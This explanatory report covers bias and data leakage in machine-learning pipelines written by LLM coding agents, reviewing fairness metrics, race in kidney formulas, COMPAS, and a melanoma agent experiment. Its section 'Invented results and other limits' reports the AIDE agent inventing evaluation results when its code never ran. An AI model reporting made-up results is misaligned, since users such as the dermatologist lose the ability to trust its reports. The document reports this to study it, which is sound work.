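| Employee performance | Sex, age, city |
| Health insurance charges | Sex, age, region |
| Creditworthiness | Race, sex, age |
| Passing the bar exam | Race, sex, age |

The test used 50 versions of the request for each dataset. Every version listed the sensitive attributes, up to 11 ordinary ones such as previous convictions or exam marks, and three planted attributes that couldn't help with prediction: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. The language model could use any of them but was instructed to use only the useful ones. Half of the test asked for a pipeline that trains a particular kind of model, such as a random forest. The other half asked for a program made of if-then rules, as most earlier studies of bias in generated code had done.

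The Code Bias Score is the share of programs that use a given sensitive attribute to make the prediction. If 45 of the 50 bar exam programs use race, the score for race is 90%. Bui and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 3 27B, read the programs and list the attributes that affected the result. Its lists were right for 98% of a sample of 126 programs that one of the researchers had checked by hand.

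On average, the pipelines used a sensitive attribute about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% for the if-then programs. Pipeline averages ranged from 71% for Gemma 3 27B to 99% for CodeGemma 7B. The models weren't simply copying every column, since Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the planted ones.

Models can use sensitive attributes far more often in pipelines than in if-then rules. When Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote if-then rules to predict income, it made no significant use of race, but 94% of its pipelines for the same task included it. With five ordinary attributes to choose from, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive ones in 90% of its if-then programs for the crime data, but with 90 ordinary attributes it did so in only 20%. The same change reduced the share of its pipelines that used sensitive attributes only from 95% to 93%.

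One possible reason for the difference is that an if-then rule about race looks like discrimination to anyone who reads it, because the programmer has to write down which race gets the worse result. In a pipeline, the programmer only has to name the column, and training determines how race affects the result. Failure to recognize sensitive attributes doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Bui and colleagues showed the models finished code and asked whether it used sensitive attributes, the models were about equally accurate for if-then rules and pipelines.

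Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, ran decision rules written by GPT-4o on real records, changing one attribute of each person at a time. They counted a rule as biased if this changed the decision for more than about a tenth of the people. In the COMPAS data, 82% of the rules were biased by age, 74% by sex and only 7% by race. None of the income rules were biased by race. Bui and colleagues' results are a reason to test separately how GPT-4o's pipelines use race, rather than rely on tests of rules like these, though GPT-4o wasn't among their ten models.

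Each of the ten models wrote its program in a single reply, without seeing the data or running any code, so none was working as an agent. Nine were open-weight models, several from 2024, and the tenth was GPT-5 Mini, so all were much weaker than the best models of December 2026. An agent that can run its code might find that race doesn't improve its predictions and drop it. But if race raises the validation score even slightly, an agent that searches the way AIDE does will keep it.

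### What the score misses

The Code Bias Score counts every use of a sensitive attribute as a risk, which is sometimes too strict. A readmission model that ignored age, for example, would probably be worse for old people. Bui and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to use such attributes, such as correcting a bias, but they want the reason stated. They checked two samples of 90 pipelines by hand. Every pipeline that used a sensitive attribute included it as an ordinary feature, with no technique for making the model fairer. They acknowledge that a model with race among its features may or may not make biased predictions, depending on the data, and they couldn't test this because they never ran the code.

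The score is also too lenient, because a pipeline can leave out race and still treat people differently by race. Neither the health-spending software nor PredPol's algorithm used race, and both disadvantaged Black people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains how a lender could do this on purpose by scoring applicants only by neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. If people of different races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores will be calibrated and an auditor who checks calibration will find no problem. But the lender will refuse reliable minority borrowers who live in neighbourhoods where many others default. The paper adds that an inexperienced developer who leaves out important features can have the same effect by accident.

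A language model might also bring race into a decision by guessing it from a person's name and address, even if the table has no column for race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing decisions against both the attribute the agent inferred and the true one.

#### Sex in reoffending scores

Leaving out a protected characteristic can make predictions worse for the people the omission is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of women convicted of crimes, who are typically less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime later. A model that leaves out sex therefore tends to overstate these women's risk, and a judge who relies on it may treat them too harshly.

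Suppose that 50% of men with a certain record later commit a violent crime, compared with 30% of women with the same record. If 80% of defendants with that record are men, a model that doesn't use sex as an input will give them all a risk of 46%. This is 16 percentage points too high for the women and 4 points too low for the men. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women to avoid this.

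The objection to using sex in a risk score is that a man gets a higher score than a woman with the same record because of what other men have done. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to the use of sex in his score, but in 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled against him on the ground that including sex made the scores more accurate.

The case for including a protected characteristic also depends on the label. Like neighbourhood, race may improve predictions of arrests but worsen predictions of crime, because arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers believe arrests for violent crime are less distorted than arrests for minor offences such as drug use. So the same characteristic can correct a bias with one label and add to it with another, and a reviewer can't tell which from a list of features alone.

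#### Race in kidney formulas

Doctors have long disputed a formula that estimates kidney function from only a few features. A laboratory usually measures creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the formula converts the result into an estimate of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The standard formula therefore gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine result.

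Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared three versions of the formula with direct measurements of GFR in 4,050 people, about 14% of them Black (*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, 2021). The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
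| Race term deleted, everything else unchanged | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Fitted again from the start without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term, as some hospitals had already done, gave the largest error for Black patients. Refitting the formula without the term spread the error across all patients. Both changes increased the difference between the groups from 3.2 to 7.6. The Code Bias Score would flag the original formula and pass the two without the race term.

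The direction of the error matters as much as its size. An estimate of kidney function that is too high makes a patient look healthier than she is, which can delay when she starts to build up waiting time for a transplant. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the US transplant network banned formulas that included race in June 2022, and from January 2023 it let Black candidates recover the waiting time they had lost. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025, typically 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and did not change significantly for others.

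An estimate that is too low can also harm patients with cancer, because doctors use GFR to set doses of some cancer drugs and to decide who can join a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with the records of 340 Black patients. When they deleted the race term, the number of patients who would be excluded or given an adjusted dose under the guidelines rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Deleting the term could therefore hinder a Black patient's cancer treatment even if it helps the same patient get a transplant.

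Experts disagreed about whether an accurate estimate of kidney function (eGFR) should take race into account. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts what one writer called a "duel over accuracy" around the task force that two American kidney organisations set up in 2020. Some thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought that sorting patients into Black and non-Black, with no regard to ancestry or social circumstances, lacked scientific merit. In 2021, the task force recommended removing race from the calculation.

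Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, makes the dispute less important. Cystatin C is a small protein whose level depends less than creatinine's on factors such as muscle mass. Inker and colleagues found that formulas using both substances and no race were more accurate than the new creatinine formulas, with a smaller difference between groups. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) also found that combining the tests improved accuracy. The 2021 formula without race gave a result within 30% of the true value for 88% of patients using creatinine alone, and for 95% using both substances. Only 60 of the 1,167 patients were Black, so Lamb and colleagues call for more research on which formula to use for Black patients. The cystatin C test costs about £3.80, compared with 43p for creatinine.

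Race in the old formula was partly a proxy for something that nobody had measured. The best solution was to measure something better, which an agent can't do with only the table it was given.

### Why "be fair" is not a specification

If the list of features isn't enough to judge whether a model is fair, people can examine its mistakes, but they can still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

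The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk, while White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that about the same share of Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both statements were true. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score whose high-risk rating is equally accurate for both groups can't also make both kinds of error equally often in each group.

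Her argument uses four numbers, each calculated separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the model flags anyway.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who do reoffend whom the model fails to flag.

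Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 50% reoffend, and in group B 30% do. The model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, so 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 70% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Others flagged, if 70% of flags are correct | 150 | 90 |
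| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |

A person in group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. Nothing about the model's design has caused this, since the third row follows from the first two and the PPV. In symbols, a group of N people has pN reoffenders, and the model flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

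FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same positive predictive value for both can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both. The exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, and nobody has built one for crime. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. The error rates differed between the groups at the cut-off ProPublica used for "high-risk", and also at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred.

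Equalising the false-positive rates in the example means giving something else up. The model could flag another 120 people in group B who won't reoffend. This would raise that group's false-positive rate to 0.30, but only half of its flags would then be correct, and 120 people would be worse off for no benefit. Or the model could flag fewer people in group A while keeping the PPV at 0.7. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 0.13, it would have to miss 70% of the group's reoffenders instead of 30%.

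Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is a reason not to require equal error rates. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if necessary, and apply the same cut-off to everyone. We should then expect error rates to differ when one group has more high-risk people than another. They recognise that the strength of this argument depends on the label, because a difference in recorded base rates may partly reflect where police make arrests.

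Chouldechova examines how flagging people as high risk can affect their sentences. In her example, a court gives everyone it flags the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who won't reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average prison terms is then the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With sentences of three years and one year, people in group A who would never have reoffended spend about four months longer in prison on average than those in group B, a harm that exists whether or not the scores are accurate. She notes that the analysis changes if a high score brings help instead of punishment.

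A simpler definition, statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The model in the example flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails. Chouldechova thinks this definition suits admissions or hiring better than predictions of crime.

"Be fair" could therefore mean leaving out race, flagging equal shares, making equal errors or making a flag equally reliable, and in most real data an agent can't do all of these at once. The readmission hospital would need to give a more specific instruction. For example, it could ask for a model that flags the same share of Black and White patients among those who do come back, to within three percentage points, at the cut-off the nurses will use. This limits the difference in false negative rates, which matters here because a flag brings a phone call and the patients who lose out are those the model misses. The agent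 would also have to keep the race column in the table for testing, even if the model doesn't use it.

Developers can also build fairness into the score that guides the search. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) does this with AutoML, an older kind of software that searches for pipelines without a language model. Its objective combines two measures of predictive performance with three of fairness, including statistical parity and equal error rates. When base rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy both statistical parity and equal error rates only if its predictions are unrelated to the outcome, so the search has to compromise between them. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each measure and which groups to compare.

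### Telling a language model to avoid bias

Users who know none of this can still add a sentence about fairness to their request. Bui and colleagues tested four such instructions on nine of their models, leaving out GPT-5 Mini to save money. The figures below show the share of pipelines that used a given sensitive attribute, averaged over the models.

| Instruction | Use of sensitive attributes |
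|---|---|
| Avoid biased code | 90% |
| Avoid biased code, and think step by step | 82% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes | 66% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 58% |

The general request left the original figure of about 88% almost unchanged, and for Gemma 3 27B the figure rose from 71% to 83%. Even the most effective of the four left more than half. In one example, the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to think step by step and use no sensitive attributes. Its response left out favourite colour and favourite prime number as possibly irrelevant, but kept race and foreign birth.

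Naming the columns to avoid worked far better. Bui and colleagues told four models not to use "race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city, region". Use of these attributes fell from 89% to 4% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 79% to 3% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 71% to 9% for Gemma 3 27B. CodeGemma 7B, the smallest, still used them 76% of the time. So the larger models could follow the instruction once they had a list. But the user has to know which columns to name, and the list doesn't stop a model from using proxies for them. In the kidney example, following the list would have produced one of the two formulas with the wider gap.

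*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 tasks that each ask for a function to decide something about a person, such as whether they qualify for a benefit or suit a job. Each function applies written rules and returns yes or no, without training a model on data. The researchers ran each function on descriptions of people who differed in only one sensitive attribute, and counted it as biased if the answer changed. Older models sometimes did worse with a fairness instruction than without one.

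GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote biased functions 61% of the time. When it was told to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", the rate rose to 73%. Google's codechat-bison rose from 40% to 56%, Claude 3 Haiku hardly changed, and CodeLlama 70B improved slightly. The instruction asked for both reasoning and fairness, so it isn't clear which caused the increase. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the use of sensitive attributes in Bui and colleagues' study, which tested mostly newer models.

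Rabbi and colleagues also tried a team of agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A requirements engineer described the task, an architect planned the code, a developer wrote it and a tester checked it. The team's functions were biased 24.5% of the time. When the researchers added the line "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias" to the instructions for every role, the share rose to 31.1%.

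The researchers suggest that when every agent is responsible for fairness, none of them acts on it, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. The share of biased functions was 30.5% when only the developer had the extra line and 30.9% when only the tester had it, about as bad as when all the agents had it. The increase could also be partly luck, because it is the difference between about 91 biased functions out of 293 and 72 out of 294, and the researchers ran each version only once. The result is fair evidence that the extra line didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo, but weak evidence that it did harm.

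The composition of the team seems to have mattered more. The share of biased functions was 20.8% without the tester and 37.0% without both the tester and the requirements engineer. The requirements engineer's job included specifying which attributes the task needed before the team wrote code. Rabbi and colleagues developed this step into a separate group of fairness agents. One sorts the attributes into those the task requires and those the code may not use, which include any the task doesn't mention. Others review and rewrite the finished code using that list. Over three rounds, the share of biased functions fell from 48.4% to 16.9%, and the functions made better use of the required attributes. Most of the remaining bias involved employment status, which the reviewing agent apparently tended to accept as relevant when it appeared next to income.

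This fits with Bui and colleagues' finding that a list of columns works better than an appeal to fairness. But both studies define success as not using an attribute, so they don't show whether a trained model would make equally good predictions for different groups.

### The melanoma experiment

Richter and colleagues did test that, with real agents and trained models. In their test, the user is a dermatologist who wants a model to tell from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is cancerous. The model should work about equally well on light and dark skin.

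Richter and colleagues gave the agents Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. They renamed and shuffled its columns and removed web links so that the agents would be less able to rely on solutions remembered from training. They then tested the finished models on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection the agents never saw. It has 656 images, balanced between light and dark skin, with similar patients and diagnoses in both groups.

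They wrote four versions of the request, each adding to the one before:

1. The dermatologist describes the images and asks for a model to classify the marks as malignant or benign.
2. She adds, "Be fair towards skin tone."
3. She explains that the difference in AUC between light and dark skin should be as small as possible, without making the model worse overall.
4. She suggests methods, such as adding copies of images from under-represented groups or giving those groups more weight in training.

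The two agents were AIDE, which used its default mix of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and Amazon's MLZero, which used GPT-4.1. Each had 20 steps of up to an hour on a powerful graphics processor. Each agent ran seven times for each request, giving 28 runs per agent.

Richter and colleagues compared the results with a panel of three dermatologists who had classified the same test images, and with three pipelines written by experts. The expert pipelines all trained a fairly small image model for 30 rounds, saved several versions during training, and selected one based on both the overall AUC and the gap between skin tones, so that neither would be too poor. They cleaned the data differently. One removed duplicate and unreliable images, and another also removed images of conditions irrelevant to the question.

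The agents did worse than the experts on both accuracy and fairness, and their results varied much more from run to run. Every agent's pipeline had an AUC at least 10 points below the dermatologists' (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The expert pipeline with duplicates removed had a far smaller gap between skin tones than any agent's pipeline. AIDE had higher AUCs and smaller gaps than MLZero, although it used only about 6 million tokens compared with MLZero's 86 million. The more detailed requests didn't make either agent's models fairer.

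#### What the code did about skin tone

Richter and colleagues read the generated code to find out why. The plain request to be fair had no visible effect on AIDE. With either of the first two requests, its pipelines didn't read the skin-tone column, measure fairness or try to improve it. Such pipelines can't detect poor performance on dark skin, yet they are faultless by Bui and colleagues' measure because they don't use the sensitive attribute.

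Three of AIDE's seven pipelines correctly measured the AUC gap and tried to reduce it with the third request, which defined the gap. All seven did so with the fourth. A dermatologist would therefore have needed to know what an AUC gap was, and preferably some ways to reduce it, for AIDE to reliably account for skin tone.

MLZero behaved differently. With the first request, about half of its pipelines used skin tone as a feature alongside the image, but took no other step to address it. When asked to be fair, MLZero still used skin tone as a feature and also weighted malignant and benign images differently. This weighting is a standard correction for having more of one diagnosis than the other, and is unrelated to skin tone. Someone skimming the code for the word "weight" might have mistaken it for the requested fairness measure. With the third request, two pipelines also reported the AUC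 for each group. With the fourth, two of the seven pipelines gave more weight to some skin tones than others.

Even the pipelines that weighted images by skin tone weren't fairer. In the intermediate results Richter and colleagues examined, the AUC for the darkest skin was often close to 50, the score expected from guessing. Giving an image ten times the weight has much the same effect on training as including ten copies of it. Errors on that image count for more, but the model gets no new examples of melanoma on dark skin. Weighting can help when a model could learn to recognise something but doesn't because examples are rare. Here the models seem not to have learned to recognise melanoma on the darkest skin at all. New images, a better image model or cleaner data might have helped, but reweighting the same images was unlikely to.

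Targeting the gap alone is risky too, because a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 50 on both light and dark skin, and so a gap of zero. For this reason, the third request also asked the agent not to make the model worse overall, and a report on fairness needs to give the AUC for each group as well as the gap.

*SemPipes* (2026), which compares agents with another way of building pipelines, includes a related task in which AIDE had to create additional data to make a model fairer. The paper reports that AIDE produced no valid pipeline because its data preparation code had a leak, meaning that the code used information it shouldn't have had.

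#### Invented results and other limits

An ordinary coding fault led AIDE to invent results. Many of its scripts kept their main instructions in a block that Python runs only when someone starts the file directly. AIDE started them another way, so those instructions did not run. A dermatologist would have had little reason to look for this. Asking for a fairness figure would not have protected her, because AIDE could have invented an AUC for each of two groups and reported the difference. She could have caught the problem by running the saved model on a few images herself.

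Richter and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it covers a single task. It used images, but hospitals, police forces and schools mostly have tables, and agents may do better with those. Moving from one collection of images to another is also difficult for any model. Seven runs per request are enough to show that results vary widely but not to detect a small improvement from one request to the next.

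The most important limit is the age of the language models. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Newer agents would probably have higher AUCs, because scores on MLE-bench have risen a lot since then. They might also be better at working out how to measure fairness when asked to "be fair", since current models have the knowledge this requires. It is harder to predict whether they would check skin tone when the request doesn't mention it, because the check takes time and doesn't raise the validation score. Richter and colleagues have published their code and logs, so anyone with access to a newer agent could give it the same four requests and compare the results.

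## Data leakage in generated pipelines

Richter and colleagues could see how badly the melanoma models performed because they tested them on images that the agents never had. A hospital that asks an agent for a readmission model rarely has a second set of patients to test it on, so it usually has only the AUC that the agent's own pipeline calculated. That AUC can be much too high if the pipeline has data leakage.

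Data leakage means building or testing a model with information that belongs to the test data or that will not be available when the model makes its predictions. The model then scores better in the test than it will on new cases. This mistake is common. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites a running count by Kapoor and Narayanan, which had reached 648 published papers with leakage in 30 fields by mid-2024.

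### Six ways for information to leak

The mildest leak comes from preparing the data before splitting it into training and test data. For example, an agent building a model for a school might rescale attendance and exam marks so that each has an average of 0 and a similar spread. If it calculates the averages over all students before setting some aside for testing, the test students slightly affect the training data. Filling gaps in blood results with the median of all patients causes the same leak.

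Data preparation does more harm when it uses the label. Suppose a police force has 300 facts about each address, and the agent keeps the 20 most closely related to past burglaries. If it ranks the facts using all the records, the choice of features depends partly on the outcomes at the test addresses. Target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome in that category, can leak in the same way. An agent might replace each school's name with the school's dropout rate, calculated from all the records. If a school has only five students in the table and one of them is in the test data, that student's outcome accounts for a fifth of the rate.

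Duplicate records let a model score well by memorizing training records that reappear in the test data. Two officers might each file a report on the same burglary, and a random split can put one report in the training data and the other in the test data. Pipelines also create duplicates. When few students drop out, a common technique called oversampling copies the dropouts' records so that the model sees more of them. If the agent does this before the split, copies of the same student's record end up in both the training and test data.

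A patient with six hospital stays has six different records, so a search for duplicate records won't find them. But her age, illnesses and address hardly change between stays. If a random split puts four of her stays in the training data and two in the test data, the model can do well on those two by relying on details specific to her, which won't help with patients who are new to the hospital.

Splitting data at random can also leak information from the future into training. A police model built from a random split of burglaries between 2020 and 2025 may be trained on incidents from November 2025 and tested on incidents from March 2021. In use, it will have to predict new incidents from past ones only.

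Finally, a feature can leak if it is recorded after the outcome. A school's table might include the date of an exit interview, which exists only for students who have left. A model can predict dropping out almost perfectly from that column, but the column is empty for every student now at the school. Splitting the data correctly doesn't help, because the column reveals the outcome in both the training and test data. *Label leakage unmasked* describes an extreme case in autism screening, where models used as features the answers to a questionnaire whose score defined the label, so they only had to learn to add up the score.

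### Finding patterns in random numbers

A short program in Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, shows how large the effect can be when features leak through selection:

1. The program creates 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers each. These could stand for 200 patients with 10,000 laboratory measurements.
2. It gives every row a label of 0 or 1 at random, so nothing in the numbers can predict the label.
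3. It ranks the 10,000 columns by how closely they match the labels in all 200 rows, and keeps the best 25.
4. It splits the rows into 150 for training and 50 for testing.
5. It trains a model on the 150 rows and predicts the labels of the other 50.

The reported accuracy is 0.76 (38 correct out of 50), but the model's true accuracy is 0.5, because it can do no better than chance on new rows.

The mistake is in step 3. Across 200 rows, a column of random numbers typically has a correlation with the labels of about 0.07, positive or negative, by chance. Among 10,000 such columns, the 25 with the strongest correlations all reach about 0.2 or more. These correlations are measured over all 200 rows, including the 50 that step 4 later sets aside, so the columns seem to work on the test data too. Each column predicts the labels only weakly, but 25 of them together are enough to get three answers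 in four right.

Splitting the rows first and choosing the columns using only the 150 training rows would correct the program. The chosen columns would look just as good in training but would have no relation to the test labels, so accuracy would fall to about 0.5. With only 50 test rows, the measured accuracy could still be anywhere from roughly 0.36 to 0.64. The two versions contain nearly the same lines in a different order. Someone who skims the faulty one will see a split, a model and a test, and may well conclude that the program is correct.

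Yang and colleagues also wrote a program to search for leaks of this general type in more than 100,000 public notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code with results. It found leakage in nearly 30% of them, including tutorials and competition entries that other people copy from. The count includes mild leaks, so it doesn't mean that 30% of the results were badly wrong.

### How much each leak adds

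Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of several kinds of leak. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 public datasets with a yes-or-no label, half of which had fewer than about 1,900 rows. In most of the experiments, Roth analysed each dataset correctly and then again with one deliberate leak, and compared the AUCs. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with eight datasets, three kinds of model, five random splits and five leaks, which gives 600 pairs. The table shows the average change in AUC.

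| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns using all rows | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps using all rows | Not tested | −0.001 |
| Target encoding using all rows | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Choosing among few features using all rows | +0.001 | Not tested |
| Choosing among many features using all rows | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Copies of test records in the training data | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
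| Random split of records that change over time | +0.023 | Not tested |
| Same item on both sides of the split | +0.01 | Not tested |

Textbooks usually give the example of scaling, as Roth points out, but it matters least. Suppose a hospital has 800 patients for training and 200 for testing, and the average age is 62.0 in the training data but 62.3 overall. An agent that scales before splitting will subtract 62.3 from everyone's age instead of 62.0. This shifts all the patients by the same small amount, so their order doesn't change, and the new average doesn't reveal which of the 200 test patients returned to the hospital. Target encoding and feature selection before the split do leak this information, because they use the test patients' labels.

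Roth ran the same test on other preparation steps that don't use the label, and none raised the AUC by more than 0.005. Splitting the data first still makes sense, since it takes no extra work. Sharma adds that earlier theoretical work found bias from some label-free steps, such as grouping rare categories, so Roth's result can't be assumed to hold for all of them.

The size of the other leaks depends on the data and the model. Target encoding leaks more when fewer records share a category. Sharma added a made-up category with no relation to the label and fitted logistic regression, a simple standard model. The leak added 0.059 when each category had about two records, 0.029 with five and only 0.006 with fifty. Target-encoding patients' full postcodes is therefore much riskier for a hospital than target-encoding its six wards.

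The effect of leakage from feature selection depends mostly on the number of columns. Roth found almost no effect in ordinary tables with more rows than columns, but an average effect of 0.018 in 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, and as much as 0.10 in some of them. Sharma's figure of 0.019 is consistent with the near-zero result because Sharma had added at least 150 columns of random numbers to every dataset. Duplicates do the most harm to flexible models that can memorise single records. In Sharma's tests, copying a fifth of the test records into the training data raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 and that of logistic regression by 0.007.

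Leakage can greatly inflate a model's measured performance when the dataset is small. Roth found that oversampling raised the AUC by 0.069 with 2,000 rows and by 0.247 with 50. A clinic that gives an agent the records of 50 patients could therefore mistake a useless model for a good one.

These averages are uncertain. Sharma's 95% interval for target encoding runs from 0.006 to 0.049, and one dataset, with a rise of 0.098, accounts for much of the average. Roth's figure for time comes from 14 datasets, and only eight showed any rise. In one of them, on credit card fraud, the effect was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 in the full data. The figure for having the same item in both the training and test data comes from a single dataset of clicks on advertisements. Roth expects a larger effect in patient records but couldn't test this, because access to them requires data agreements.

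Both studies also inserted the leaks on purpose and mostly used tables whose rows are independent. Hospital stays, burglaries on one street and pupils in one school are not independent. The rankings in the table are therefore a poor guide to which leak will be worst in a hospital, where the same patients keep returning and staff fill in many columns late. Roth develops software that blocks leaks and so has a professional and possibly commercial interest in the subject, but the finding that the best-known leak is harmless does little to advance that interest.

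### What 0.04 does at a threshold

One of the largest effects in Roth's study came from trying ten versions of a model on the test data and reporting the best, which raised the AUC by an average of 0.040 over a version picked at random. Because of that baseline, a little of the gain was real, but for a dataset of typical size about 90% of it was probably luck.

Leakage that inflates a model's AUC by 0.04 can lead a hospital to adopt the worse of two models. Suppose the hospital will use a readmission model only if its measured AUC is at least 0.80. With this leak, any model with a true AUC between 0.76 and 0.80 would wrongly pass. A model with a true AUC of 0.77 would score 0.81 and be adopted, while a model with a true AUC of 0.79 from a second agent's leak-free pipeline would be rejected.

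Once a model with an AUC of 0.77 has passed the rule meant to exclude it, the nurses would have little chance of noticing that it performs worse than one with an AUC of 0.81. Suppose that 150 of the next 1,000 patients will come back and the nurses can call 100 people. If the risk scores follow bell curves of equal width among patients who return and patients who don't, the model with an AUC of 0.81 would put 54 of the 150 on the call list, and the other would put 47 there. Seven more missed patients in a thousand won't stand out from ordinary variation.

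### Diagnosis codes in predictions of death

Neither Roth nor Sharma measured the effect of features recorded after the outcome, which can be far larger. Diagnosis codes, which are listed for every stay in a US hospital, are a good example. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders typically assign the codes after discharge, for payment, and don't record when a doctor made the diagnosis. The codes still look like harmless medical facts, and a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital would seem to need to know what is wrong with the patient.

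*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, she goes into septic shock, and several days later her heart stops and she dies. On the first day her doctors know only about the pain, but the finished record also lists everything that followed.

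To test how well such codes predict death, the researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. They trained three common kinds of model on the codes alone, with no blood results, vital signs or drugs. The AUCs were 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, higher than those of published models that used the same data and many more features.

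The codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A prediction of death based on a code for brain death is no use to a doctor. Some leaks were harder to spot. One model relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because staff record such injuries only when the patient isn't in danger.

Ramadan and colleagues had split the data carefully, testing on later admissions than those they trained on and removing patients who appeared in both sets. Leakage remained because it came from the columns. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, allege leakage in a model of high blood pressure whose developers had also tested it on the following year's records.

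The study of diagnosis codes doesn't show how much of the AUC was due to leakage, since the researchers fitted no comparison model without the late codes. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison on the same database, though with different columns. Its models were meant to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient would die. Adding the length of stay, procedures and later blood results raised the AUC by 0.07 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by 0.38. The AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

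The two measures can differ so much because deaths are rare. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions and 200 deaths, and a model gives every patient who dies a higher risk score than 95% of the survivors but a lower score than the other 5%. Its AUC is 0.95. To catch all 200 deaths, the hospital would have to flag 690 patients, and 29% of the flags would be correct. If a leak raises the scores of the patients who die above those of 99% of the survivors, the AUC rises by only 0.04, to 0.99, but 67% of the flags are now correct. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would underestimate how much the leak had inflated the model's measured performance.

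Published models that predict events during a hospital stay often use that stay's diagnosis codes as features. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited per year. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) did this, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review doesn't show how common the mistake is with private hospital data, which is often less thoroughly documented.

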